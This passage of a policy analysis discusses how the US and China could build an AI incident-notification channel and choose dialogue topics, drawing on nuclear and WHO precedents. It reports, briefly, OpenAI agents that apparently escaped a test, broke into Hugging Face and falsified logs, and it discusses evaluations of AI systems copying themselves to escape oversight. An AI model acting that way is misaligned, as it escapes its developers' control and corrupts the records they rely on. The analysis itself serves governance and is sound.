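The receiving government decides how to respond, and its most dangerous decision is whether to retaliate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The sender could help by saying something the receiver can check, such as when it will shut down the servers involved. If the intrusion stops at that time, the receiver knows that the sender wanted it to end, but not whether it began by accident.

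| Step | Shared definition needed? | Shared procedure needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects the event | No | No |
| It reports to its own government | No | No, but each country needs its own rule |
| The government applies the threshold | Yes, if there is a duty to notify | Yes, a deadline for deciding |
| A named office sends a message | No | Yes, contacts, languages and a format |
| The other side confirms | No | Yes, a time limit |
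| It asks questions | Only a few technical terms | Yes, who may ask and how soon the other side answers |
| It acts | No | Useful, such as a promise to call before retaliating |

A voluntary channel could work with a staffed office on each side, a message format and a promise to answer. A duty to notify also needs a threshold for which incidents must be reported. That is harder to write, but governments have written such thresholds for other dangers.

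### The nuclear rule

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China later ratified.

The convention requires a country to give notice if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It doesn't define that phrase or set a radiation threshold. The country that had the accident decides whether the release qualifies, although it has the most reason to play the accident down. This conflict of interest matters less for fallout than it would for AI, because neighbours can measure radiation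 for themselves.

The convention is much more exact about procedure. A government must send its notice "forthwith", say what happened, when and where, and keep a contact point available at all times. It must also give the "assumed or established" cause if it has that information, so officials can send a warning before their engineers have agreed on what went wrong.

The duty doesn't cover nuclear weapons accidents, which governments may report voluntarily. A similar exception for secret military systems might make an AI channel easier to accept, though it would leave out some of the most dangerous incidents.

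### The health rule

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, gives officials more guidance. It contains four questions about an outbreak or other health event:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

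If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

Two officials could give the same four answers even if one suspected a laboratory leak and the other an infected animal, because none of the questions is about the cause.

Officials don't always agree, though. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten invented events to the national offices that apply the test. Most offices thought six of the events required notice, and agreement on these was typically about 80 per cent. On the other four it was only about 55 per cent. So the four questions work fairly well for clear cases but badly for doubtful ones. Because the events were invented, these officials also had nothing to hide. American and Chinese officials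 judging a real AI incident would probably agree less often.

### An AI version of the health rule

The following test is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. One country would notify the other if the answer to at least two questions was yes:

1. Has the event done serious harm to people, essential services or property, or could it soon do so?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
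3. Has it reached the other country, or is there a significant risk that it will?
4. Is there a significant risk that the other government will mistake it for an attack?

The last question replaces the one about travel and trade, since both are about how other countries might react. The table applies the test to the two incidents of 2026, using public information.

| | Hugging Face: notify China? | Medicare portal: notify China? | Medicare portal: notify Australia? |
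|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Debatable | No | Debatable |
| Unusual or unexpected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reaches the other country | Yes, a significant risk | No | Yes |
| Could look like an attack | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Result | Notify | Don't notify | Notify |

The Hugging Face intrusion passes the test because Chinese companies publish models on the platform and could easily have been affected. The Medicare incident would have required a message to Australia but not to China. If the portal had been Chinese, China would have been entitled to a message, and it would have had more reason than Australia to suspect an attack.

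Officials who disagree about an incident's cause could still agree on whether to use the channel. An American official might think that OpenAI's agents escaped from a reasonable test, while a Chinese official might blame lax regulation or even suspect that somebody ordered the attack. To use the channel, they would only need to agree that it was unusual for hundreds of agents to break into a company and that Chinese users of the platform were at risk.

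The two-answer rule can also give a clear result when the governments disagree about an answer. Suppose they agree on three of the four answers and dispute the last. If at least two of the agreed answers are yes, notice is due regardless of the fourth. If none is yes, notice isn't due, because the fourth could add only one. The dispute affects the result only when exactly one agreed answer is yes. If the test had only one question, every dispute about the answer would affect the result.

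Suppose an American company's agent flooded China with forged videos of Chinese leaders. Chinese officials would probably call this serious harm, and American officials might not. Both sides could still agree that it was unusual and had reached China, so the test would require notice. If the agent had only posted ordinary criticism of the Chinese government, they might disagree about both the harm and whether anything unusual had happened, and the test would not settle whether notice was due.

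### Existing legal definitions

Several governments and organisations have already defined a serious incident for their own purposes. The Chinese rules in the table cover cybersecurity in general, while the others are specifically about AI.

| | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
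| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Harm to networks, systems or data, graded by size; a leak of a million people's data is enough to require a report | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
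| OECD, "serious AI incident" | Much the same harms as in the EU definition | None, since reporting is voluntary |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

All four definitions are mostly about consequences. They overlap on large losses and harm to important systems, so negotiators could reasonably start there. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States but not China, has also published a common reporting form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. Officials could borrow parts of the form for their messages without adopting the OECD's definition.

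These rules fit the incidents of 2026 less well. No one is known to have died or been hurt in either. California's clause on deception might cover the Hugging Face agents because they falsified logs, but only if they were deceiving OpenAI and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The clause also excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, but a government might want to use the channel for an intrusion that had done little damage but looked like the start of an attack. The OECD has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, and an incident channel would need a similar category.

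Reporting deadlines also differ. A Chinese company generally has to report a large network incident within hours, while a company in California may have 15 days. The California company reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't conduct foreign policy. If American officials relied on the California rule alone, they could have nothing to tell Beijing until long after the incident.

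The Chinese measures also bring back the dispute over content. They grade an incident partly by how widely illegal or harmful information spreads from a hacked website. American officials wouldn't want that criterion in a joint threshold, because it could cover political speech.

### What experts would report

VOA asked several American experts what would trigger a message. Triolo suggested sending one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This rule is easy to apply and would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it could also cover many trivial events, such as an agent guessing the password to a blog.

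Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials would get far fewer messages under this threshold, but they probably wouldn't hear about either 2026 incident. They might also hear too late if the other side waited to report an attack until the hospital had shut down.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is useful for a later investigation, but it would make a poor threshold because officials often don't yet know the cause. OpenAI needed a week just to identify the agents. Sisson also says both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

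These proposals could work together if each applied to different people. Engineers could exchange routine technical notices about the intrusions Triolo describes, officials could handle the serious harm Chan describes, and leaders would deal only with incidents like Sisson's nuclear example.

In September Bessent proposed a national security event as the threshold. Both governments already know the phrase, but each would decide what it meant, and Chinese officials include political stability in national security. In November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent described each government notifying the other of a serious incident involving its own country's models. That wording leaves it unclear which government should notify the other about some incidents involving open-weight models. For example, if criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, Beijing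 might know nothing about it.

### The IAPS proposal

The most complete public design comes from Godek and Elmgren, who wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They want a standing US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's rules
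3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would supervise several subgroups, which would include technical officials and people from industry and cybersecurity. The two governments would phase in the parts. The structure is adapted from the US-China maritime talks. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, Godek and Elmgren propose using those talks and other existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link.

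This combines two of the views about cooperation, because the same body would define terms and handle incidents. Definitions come first on the list, but the notification procedures don't have to wait for them. Officials could name contacts and agree on a message format at the first meeting, then use real incidents to find out which terms cause trouble. The reviews could help clarify those terms, as the annual naval meetings helped American and Soviet officers work out what "well clear" meant.

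One weakness of Godek and Elmgren's design is the number of people it involves. They want a narrow scope, but the design has four functions and subgroups for both military and civilian matters. The division between channels could also cause confusion. If a military hacking unit lost control of an AI agent, the event would be military but not physical, so the two governments would need to decide beforehand which office should take the call.

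### Why a government might stay silent

A government may not want a rival to know that one of its systems has failed. Suppose it compares only its own costs and sends a warning when

q × D > s

Here q is the probability that the other side will notice the event and take it for an attack, D is what the resulting crisis would cost the sending government, and s is the cost of what the warning reveals. With invented values of $10 billion for D and $0.2 billion for s, the warning is worth qD = $0.5 billion if q is 5 per cent. That is more than s, so the government calls. If q is 1 per cent, the warning is worth $0.1 billion, which is less than s, so the government stays silent.

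By this reasoning, each side would mostly use the channel to report events that the other was likely to notice anyway. That is a smaller problem for preventing a crisis than for limiting damage. A government is unlikely to retaliate for something it hasn't noticed, but an agent could sit undetected in a hospital's computers while the government that knew about it said nothing.

It would help if each side had a right to ask the other about possible incidents. The WHO can ask a government to verify reports from other sources, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and got an answer on 3 January. The answer was late, but the WHO got it by asking, after a clear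 threshold for notification had failed to produce a prompt one.

In an AI incident, the victim may also be the first to know, as Hugging Face was. A channel that let the victim's government ask "Is this yours?" would be useful even if the developer's government hadn't planned to call.

### When a warning looks like a confession

A government that warns another about an AI agent from its own country may face sanctions or demands for compensation. South Africa had a similar experience after its scientists reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. Within days, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly.

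The two governments could agree that a notice isn't an admission of fault, and that a first message doesn't have to give a cause. They would find it much harder to promise not to use the information later. An American president who learned from Beijing that a Chinese AI agent had shut down a port would face strong pressure to respond, regardless of the channel's rules.

Both sides would also have to accept false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials look at 1,000 possible incidents a year and only five of them matter to the other country. Their test for which incidents to report catches four of the five, but it also wrongly selects 10 per cent of the other 995. They would send about 104 messages, only four of which would matter, and the officials receiving them might reasonably stop treating them as urgent. If the test wrongly selected only 1 per cent, they would receive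 about 14 messages, four of which would matter.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but probably miss more real incidents. Sorting messages by urgency would avoid some of this trade-off, because staff could read the routine ones in the morning. Officials also need to be able to withdraw a warning without embarrassment, or they will wait until they are certain to send one.

Routine messages also help because people who already deal with each other will find an urgent message easier to interpret. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that the US and Chinese governments should get used to talking before they face a crisis.

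### What a warning gives away

A useful warning might include the time of the event, the affected networks, the addresses to block and whether the agent is still active. It doesn't need to include the model's name, training or test results. According to EconoTimes, Chan said cooperation might begin with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, though he thought distrust could hinder it.

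Some secrets are harder to leave out of a warning. If an agent got in through a software flaw that nobody knew about, the sender might have to describe the flaw so that engineers could fix it. The receiving government's hackers could then use the same flaw against anyone who hadn't fixed it. The sender could give only the addresses at first and wait for a software update before describing the flaw, but some networks would stay exposed until then.

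Even a message with few details can reveal what the sender's AI systems can do, a problem called unintended capabilities disclosure. If Washington warned that an American agent had broken into a well-protected network, Beijing would learn that an American agent could do that. The sender can't avoid this entirely, so it may be less willing to report incidents that involve its more capable agents.

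Stanciuc, citing Nikkei, reports that before the September talks, American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Engineers at two companies could probably exchange a list of addresses faster than two governments could, but the companies would be competitors with secrets of their own, and their governments might not want them to talk without permission.

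### What the two governments haven't published

On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, an investor who commented to AFP before the summit, wondered whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

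The summit doesn't seem to have answered these questions. By early December neither government appeared to have published a threshold, a list of contacts or a procedure, though they may have agreed on some of this in private. Governments have good reasons to keep the contacts secret, but a secret threshold would leave companies guessing which events to report to their governments.

Staffing may be the easiest gap to fill. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have the technical knowledge, but it isn't a crisis office. Under the 2013 arrangement with Russia, the White House cybersecurity coordinator was the American contact on the voice line. According to an NPR report carried by WGCU, Trump recently replaced the White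 House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, so anyone who took on the job there would be new to it.

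## Which topics a dialogue can be limited to

A regular dialogue needs an agenda because, unlike an incident channel, it isn't limited to one kind of event. In September the two governments promised only to exchange views on "risks and benefits" (the Chinese foreign ministry's words, quoted in The Straits Times), and that could cover almost anything.

Researchers have tried to narrow the agenda in three ways. Some have compared what governments and companies in each country already write about AI, one former diplomat asked people with experience of such talks what could work, and others have studied what a country might lose by discussing a topic with a rival. These methods don't always point to the same topics, partly because a topic can be easy to agree on and still be dangerous to discuss.

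### Looking for overlap in documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They include regulations, technical standards, government orders, company white papers and papers in which companies describe new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people.

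The team went through the documents line by line and labelled passages by the AI risk or governance approach each discussed. Most of the labels came from AGORA, a catalogue of AI policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team added two labels, one for dangerous capabilities and one for using AI to improve safety. This produced 430 labelled passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American.

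Two of the researchers then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each topic, and discussed any differences until they reached a joint rating. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if it showed some shared understanding but also key differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
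|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, officials and experts together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) |
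| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

Two countries can appear to share a topic when they are using the same words for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a think tank under China's industry ministry tests whether AI models give out information about hazardous chemicals, which sounds like the American tests for help with chemical weapons. But the think tank classified hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet.

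A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If it recited a dangerous recipe that anyone can find in a library, it would fail a test for forbidden content but add little to the danger. If it helped someone fix a failed experiment without mentioning a banned substance, it might pass the content test and be far more dangerous. Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate because of differences like this.

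A bigger problem is that the Chinese and American documents come from different kinds of authors. Companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (nearly half) but only 22 of the 189 American ones (about 12 per cent). The US executive branch produced 161 of the American passages, many of them in Biden's order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. So the study partly compares Chinese companies with a former American administration. The team also collected the documents in April 2024, before both governments said much of what they now say about AI agents.

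Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the order is no longer in force, though they expect a fair amount of continuity in American policy. They also point out that the topics with common ground aren't necessarily the ones where a dialogue would be most valuable.

One proposal would limit official talks between the two governments to some of the topics on which the countries overlap, namely dangerous capabilities and non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle the safety of ordinary commercial products. Industry groups could deal with watermarking, and Track 2 talks could take up newer ideas, such as special rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. This is a sensible way to keep official talks narrow without dropping the other subjects.

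### Asking people who have been in the talks

Shortly before the September summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a poll of 13 people by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track 2 talks about it.

They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value meant its importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

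The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but differed mainly over whether the two governments could manage it.

Four topics did best when Kimmel considered feasibility and value together:

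- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

These topics overlap, since a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a virus would come under the first three. Kimmel thinks those three did well because experts can discuss the threats in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

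The poll collects the informed opinions of thirteen people, most of whom Kimmel found through professional contacts. All seven former officials were American, so their feasibility ratings partly reflect what Americans think China would accept. If one of the seven changed a rating from 2 to 4, the average would rise by almost 0.3, which could move a topic past the halfway mark. Kimmel also took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll isn't a fully independent check on their work.

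The open-source software topic also has a practical difficulty. Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding software vulnerabilities, but in July the US government still restricted the most capable one to approved American users. Anthropic had included no Chinese institutions in Project Glasswing, its scheme to help organisations protect themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, say Chinese access to American models shouldn't be on the agenda. American engineers could still send their fixes to the people who maintain the software, and Chinese users would benefit without using the model. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but that the work itself would need close cooperation.

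### Asking what the talks could give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at the harm that joint research could do. They considered four dangers:

1. The research could make the most advanced AI more capable, including in harmful ways.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
3. It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
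4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm on purpose, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these to four areas of research and judged verification mechanisms and shared protocols less challenging for rivals. They were more worried about shared infrastructure and evaluations, though they didn't rule out either.

Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A check can be limited to what the other side has already claimed, so it need not reveal much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's planes observe their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, or a country might build into the mechanism a way to fake its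 own compliance. The team suggests developing the mechanisms in public and paying people to find flaws in them.

Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what everybody already knows, so a country gives little away by helping to write them. The main danger is that governments and companies will push for standards that suit themselves.

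Evaluations are a riskier topic because the techniques testers use to bring out a model's full ability can also be used to improve it. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers now build that instruction into their products. An American who explained how to get the best results from a model on a hacking test might also be teaching a rival how to make its own models better at hacking.

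Bucknall and colleagues didn't weigh these dangers against the benefits of cooperating, and they don't claim to have found the best areas. They all work at Western institutions. A Chinese team might have added the danger that American officials could learn from joint research where chip controls would hurt most.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, similarly looked for topics that unofficial talks could cover and that were unlikely to unintentionally disclose AI capabilities or spread knowledge of how to build AI that is better at causing harm. They found many, including whether a country needs one AI regulator or several, and whether the world needs an AI body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Experts can discuss these topics safely because they can rely on published information.

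Guest and Williams also divide evaluations into two types. Some test for offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon. Others test for evasive capabilities, which would help an AI system escape human oversight, such as the ability to copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A rival could use an offensive capability against another party, but it is harder to see why it would want an AI it couldn't control. They therefore think methods for testing evasive capabilities are safer to share than methods for testing offensive ones. Sharing them still carries some risk, because they might help someone build more capable agents.

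Even the choice of topic can reveal something. If the American delegation kept bringing up germs designed by AI, the Chinese delegation might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American company had a model that could design them.

Guest and Williams warn that sharing some safety techniques could aid censorship. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a technique that stops people from misusing a model could also stop them from using it to criticise the government. They think experts should consider this before sharing such techniques.

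### Ten possible topics

The table gives answers to four questions about each of ten topics that officials or scholars have suggested or argued over. The answers are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Topic | Do both sides gain, whatever they think of AI risk? | Can they state it without a disputed term? | Can they discuss it without revealing capabilities? | Can they keep it apart from chips? |
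|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if they stick to principles | Yes |
| Incident notification | Yes, if both report honestly | Yes, if they list events | Partly | Yes |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Yes | Yes, if they name the acts | Partly | Mostly |
| Testing before release | Partly | Partly | Depends on the test | Mostly |
| Human control of military AI | Mostly | No | Yes, if they stick to principles | Partly |
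| Securing model weights | More for the United States | Yes | General standards only | Partly |
| Verification research | Only if they expect to agree on limits | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Content rules | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls | No | No | Partly | No |
| Slowing development | No | Partly | No | No |

Failing one criterion can be enough to rule out a topic, even if it meets the others. For example, officials could discuss content rules without revealing secrets or mentioning chips, but the two governments want opposite things from those rules.

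**Nuclear command** is the most suitable topic. Both countries would suffer terribly if a machine started a nuclear war, whether they blamed a software fault or a hacker, and they have already agreed on wording in the Lima statement. Discussing details would be much harder, because how a country detects a nuclear attack is among its most closely guarded secrets.

**Misuse by non-state actors** works best as a topic if officials define it by acts rather than by people or motives. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel says the agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, and that neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Using the word "terrorist" would create a similar problem, because Beijing applies it to some Uyghur groups that Washington doesn't consider terrorists.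 The phrase "helping anyone make a biological weapon" avoids both problems.

Open-weight models could still complicate talks about criminal misuse. The surest way to keep a powerful model from criminals is not to publish it, but Chinese companies compete by publishing almost all of theirs. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should discuss how to make open models safer, but warn that China would see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry.

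**Human control of military AI** is a similar topic to nuclear command but much vaguer. TechRadar points out that the governments would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do. The Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. American officials have long defended chip controls by pointing to China's military, so anything they learned about Chinese military AI could influence the next round of controls.

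**Securing model weights** means protecting the files that contain what a model has learned. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries worry about theft. But Chinese companies have less to protect, since they publish most of their weights, and Americans count China among the likely thieves, which makes it awkward to discuss security with them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest keeping to general standards, and Guest and Williams warn against sharing details that would help someone get around the protection.

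**Verification research** carries less risk of leaks than most technical work, but it has an overlooked connection with chip smuggling. A device that showed where AI chips were and what they were doing could help two countries check that both are keeping an agreement. It could also help the United States find smuggled chips, which might make Beijing reluctant to work on it.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues say that this helped arms control. But the experiment was meant to support a treaty that the two governments had signed in 1974, so they already knew what they needed to measure. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI to verify.

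Wang and Zhu include **export controls** on their list in the essay that CSIS translated, while American officials want them off the agenda. Kimmel would leave them to the economic talks, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the Chinese and American teams discussed AI in those talks too.

**Slowing development** is a poor topic by almost every criterion. A government that doesn't fear advanced AI would gain nothing from slowing down, and a company would struggle to prove it had slowed down without revealing what it was working on. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

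### Why the methods disagree

Testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons looks like a good topic for dialogue based on the documents and the poll, but a poor one based on the studies of what talks could give away. Both governments worry about these weapons because the knowledge of how to make them is so dangerous, which is also why neither wants to teach a rival how to extract it from a model.

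Tests for evasive capabilities have the opposite problem. They are safer to share, but Siddiqui and colleagues found only some concern in China about AI that copies itself or escapes control, and far more discussion of it in the United States. The overlap has probably grown since, because China's 2025 safety framework lists these dangers. Officials could let engineers exchange methods for testing whether a model can escape oversight, but limit talks on biological weapons to agreeing that each country should test whether models can help with them, and who should run those tests.

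Nuclear risk leads the poll but isn't on the lists from Siddiqui's and Bucknall's teams. Its absence isn't evidence against discussing it, because neither team was likely to recommend talks about control of missile launches. Siddiqui's team used categories meant mainly for civilian AI policy, and Bucknall's team studied technical research.

The documents overlap strongly on unreliable systems, but the topic isn't among the poll's leading ones. Kimmel asked about serious risks, and most people wouldn't count a chatbot that gets dates wrong as one. MacCarthy and Schonander would include reliability when a mistake could do catastrophic harm, for example if an AI wrote defective code for a power grid. A topic's importance therefore depends on where people use the system, which the document study didn't rate.

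Verification research isn't among the poll's top topics either, although Bucknall and colleagues favour it. They judged how safely rivals could do the research, while Kimmel's participants judged whether governments would make progress on a topic. A verification tool can be safe to build but have no use until governments agree on something to check.

### Proposals from autumn 2026

Xiao's agenda, published in early September, covers misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. It includes misuse only by non-state actors. Leaving out governments' own uses of AI, such as surveillance, makes the agenda easier for both governments to accept.

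Xiao thinks misuse offers "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". The two countries could identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection, or work together against fraud and deepfakes. For malfunctions, she suggests a technical working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods and what each side expects of companies before they release a model. She thinks systemic risks, such as the effects of AI on jobs, education and children, may be the least politically sensitive subjects and the easiest way to show goodwill.

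Xiao wants Chinese and American watermarks to work together, so that people in either country could tell when AI had made a video. This idea has unusually broad support. In 2024, Wang and Zhu suggested comparing ways to identify AI-generated videos and text, and Siddiqui and colleagues found significant overlap on labelling. Watermarks can avoid the dispute over what people should be allowed to see because they record only how a video was made. They would no longer avoid it if they also recorded who made the video, since the police could then use them to find political critics as easily as fraudsters. Xiao's proposal for joint responses to AI-generated disinformation would be harder, because officials would have to agree on what counts as disinformation.

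Xiao also asked both governments not to impose new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which is what the United States did in November with its chip rule.

Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin after the Shenzhen summit, calls the September agreements a good first step but observes that incident notification helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but says an idea that has already become American policy stands in the way.

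Bessent already expected the two sides to compare practices for testing models before release. This differs from Abiri's topic, which is the duties a government makes companies carry out, because companies can ignore best practices. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails would be much less of an obstacle to comparing practices than to discussing duties.

The two governments could begin by explaining what they already require. China makes some AI services register their algorithms and submit security assessments. Biden's order required American companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, until Trump rescinded it. According to Brookings, Trump's June 2026 order sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on managing risks. Officials could compare these rules without promising to change them, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend for the dialogue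 as a whole.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations paid a lot of attention to politically sensitive content. If officials compared developers' duties in general, they would therefore have to discuss content rules, which the two sides can't agree on. They could avoid this by choosing a few dangers, such as biological weapons and AI agents that escape human control, and asking only about the duties that apply to them.

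### Whether the easy topics matter

A dialogue limited to easy topics may avoid everything important. Officials could spend years discussing watermarks and children's use of chatbots while companies built systems nobody could control. Kimmel accepts that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. They may want to have something to announce after a summit, look responsible, or put off binding rules.

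This objection applies most to Xiao's systemic risks. The United States and China can each protect their own children from harmful chatbots without the other's help, which is partly why the subject is an easy one for dialogue. But when an AI agent crosses a border, the country it reaches may depend on the country it came from for information.

The usual argument for easy topics is that they help people form habits they will need for harder ones. Kimmel wants a working group to start with easy exchanges of information and move on to technical and political cooperation.

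We can use invented numbers to see what this reply depends on. Suppose an agreement on an easy topic is worth 1 unit and has an 80 per cent chance of success, while an agreement on a hard topic is worth 20 units but has only a 5 per cent chance. Talks limited to the easy topic are then worth 0.8 units on average, and talks only about the hard one are worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, so the critics would be right by a small margin.

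Suppose the two sides try the easy topic first, and success there raises their chance of agreement on the hard one to 10 per cent. The overall chance of a hard agreement is then (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.09, and the talks are worth 0.8 + (0.09 × 20) = 2.6. Even if success on the easy topic made no difference to the hard one, trying both would be worth 1.8. In this example, an easy topic does harm only if it replaces the hard one.

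There isn't much evidence on how often easy topics lead to harder ones. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was an early success, but the two governments then held no official AI talks until 2026. The American and Soviet navies extended their rules for ships to cover non-military vessels within a year, and the Brookings and Tsinghua experts moved from weapons terms to AI risks. The navies and the experts had regular meetings where someone could suggest the next step, while the leaders in Lima arranged no follow-up meetings. These cases are few and uneven, but they suggest that parties move on to harder topics because they meet regularly rather than because they started with an easy one.

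Another problem with the objection is that easy topics aren't always minor. The former officials thought nuclear command was one of the two most feasible subjects, and a mistake there could kill millions of people. Biological weapons are harder to discuss safely, but they did well in the poll on feasibility and value combined. An agenda with these two subjects and incident notification would be short but not trivial.

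A limited dialogue would still leave out how fast companies build more powerful systems, which some people consider the main danger. Officials could at least agree on a date for deciding whether to add a harder topic. The September texts specified when the next meeting should take place, but not what the two sides should discuss first or afterward.
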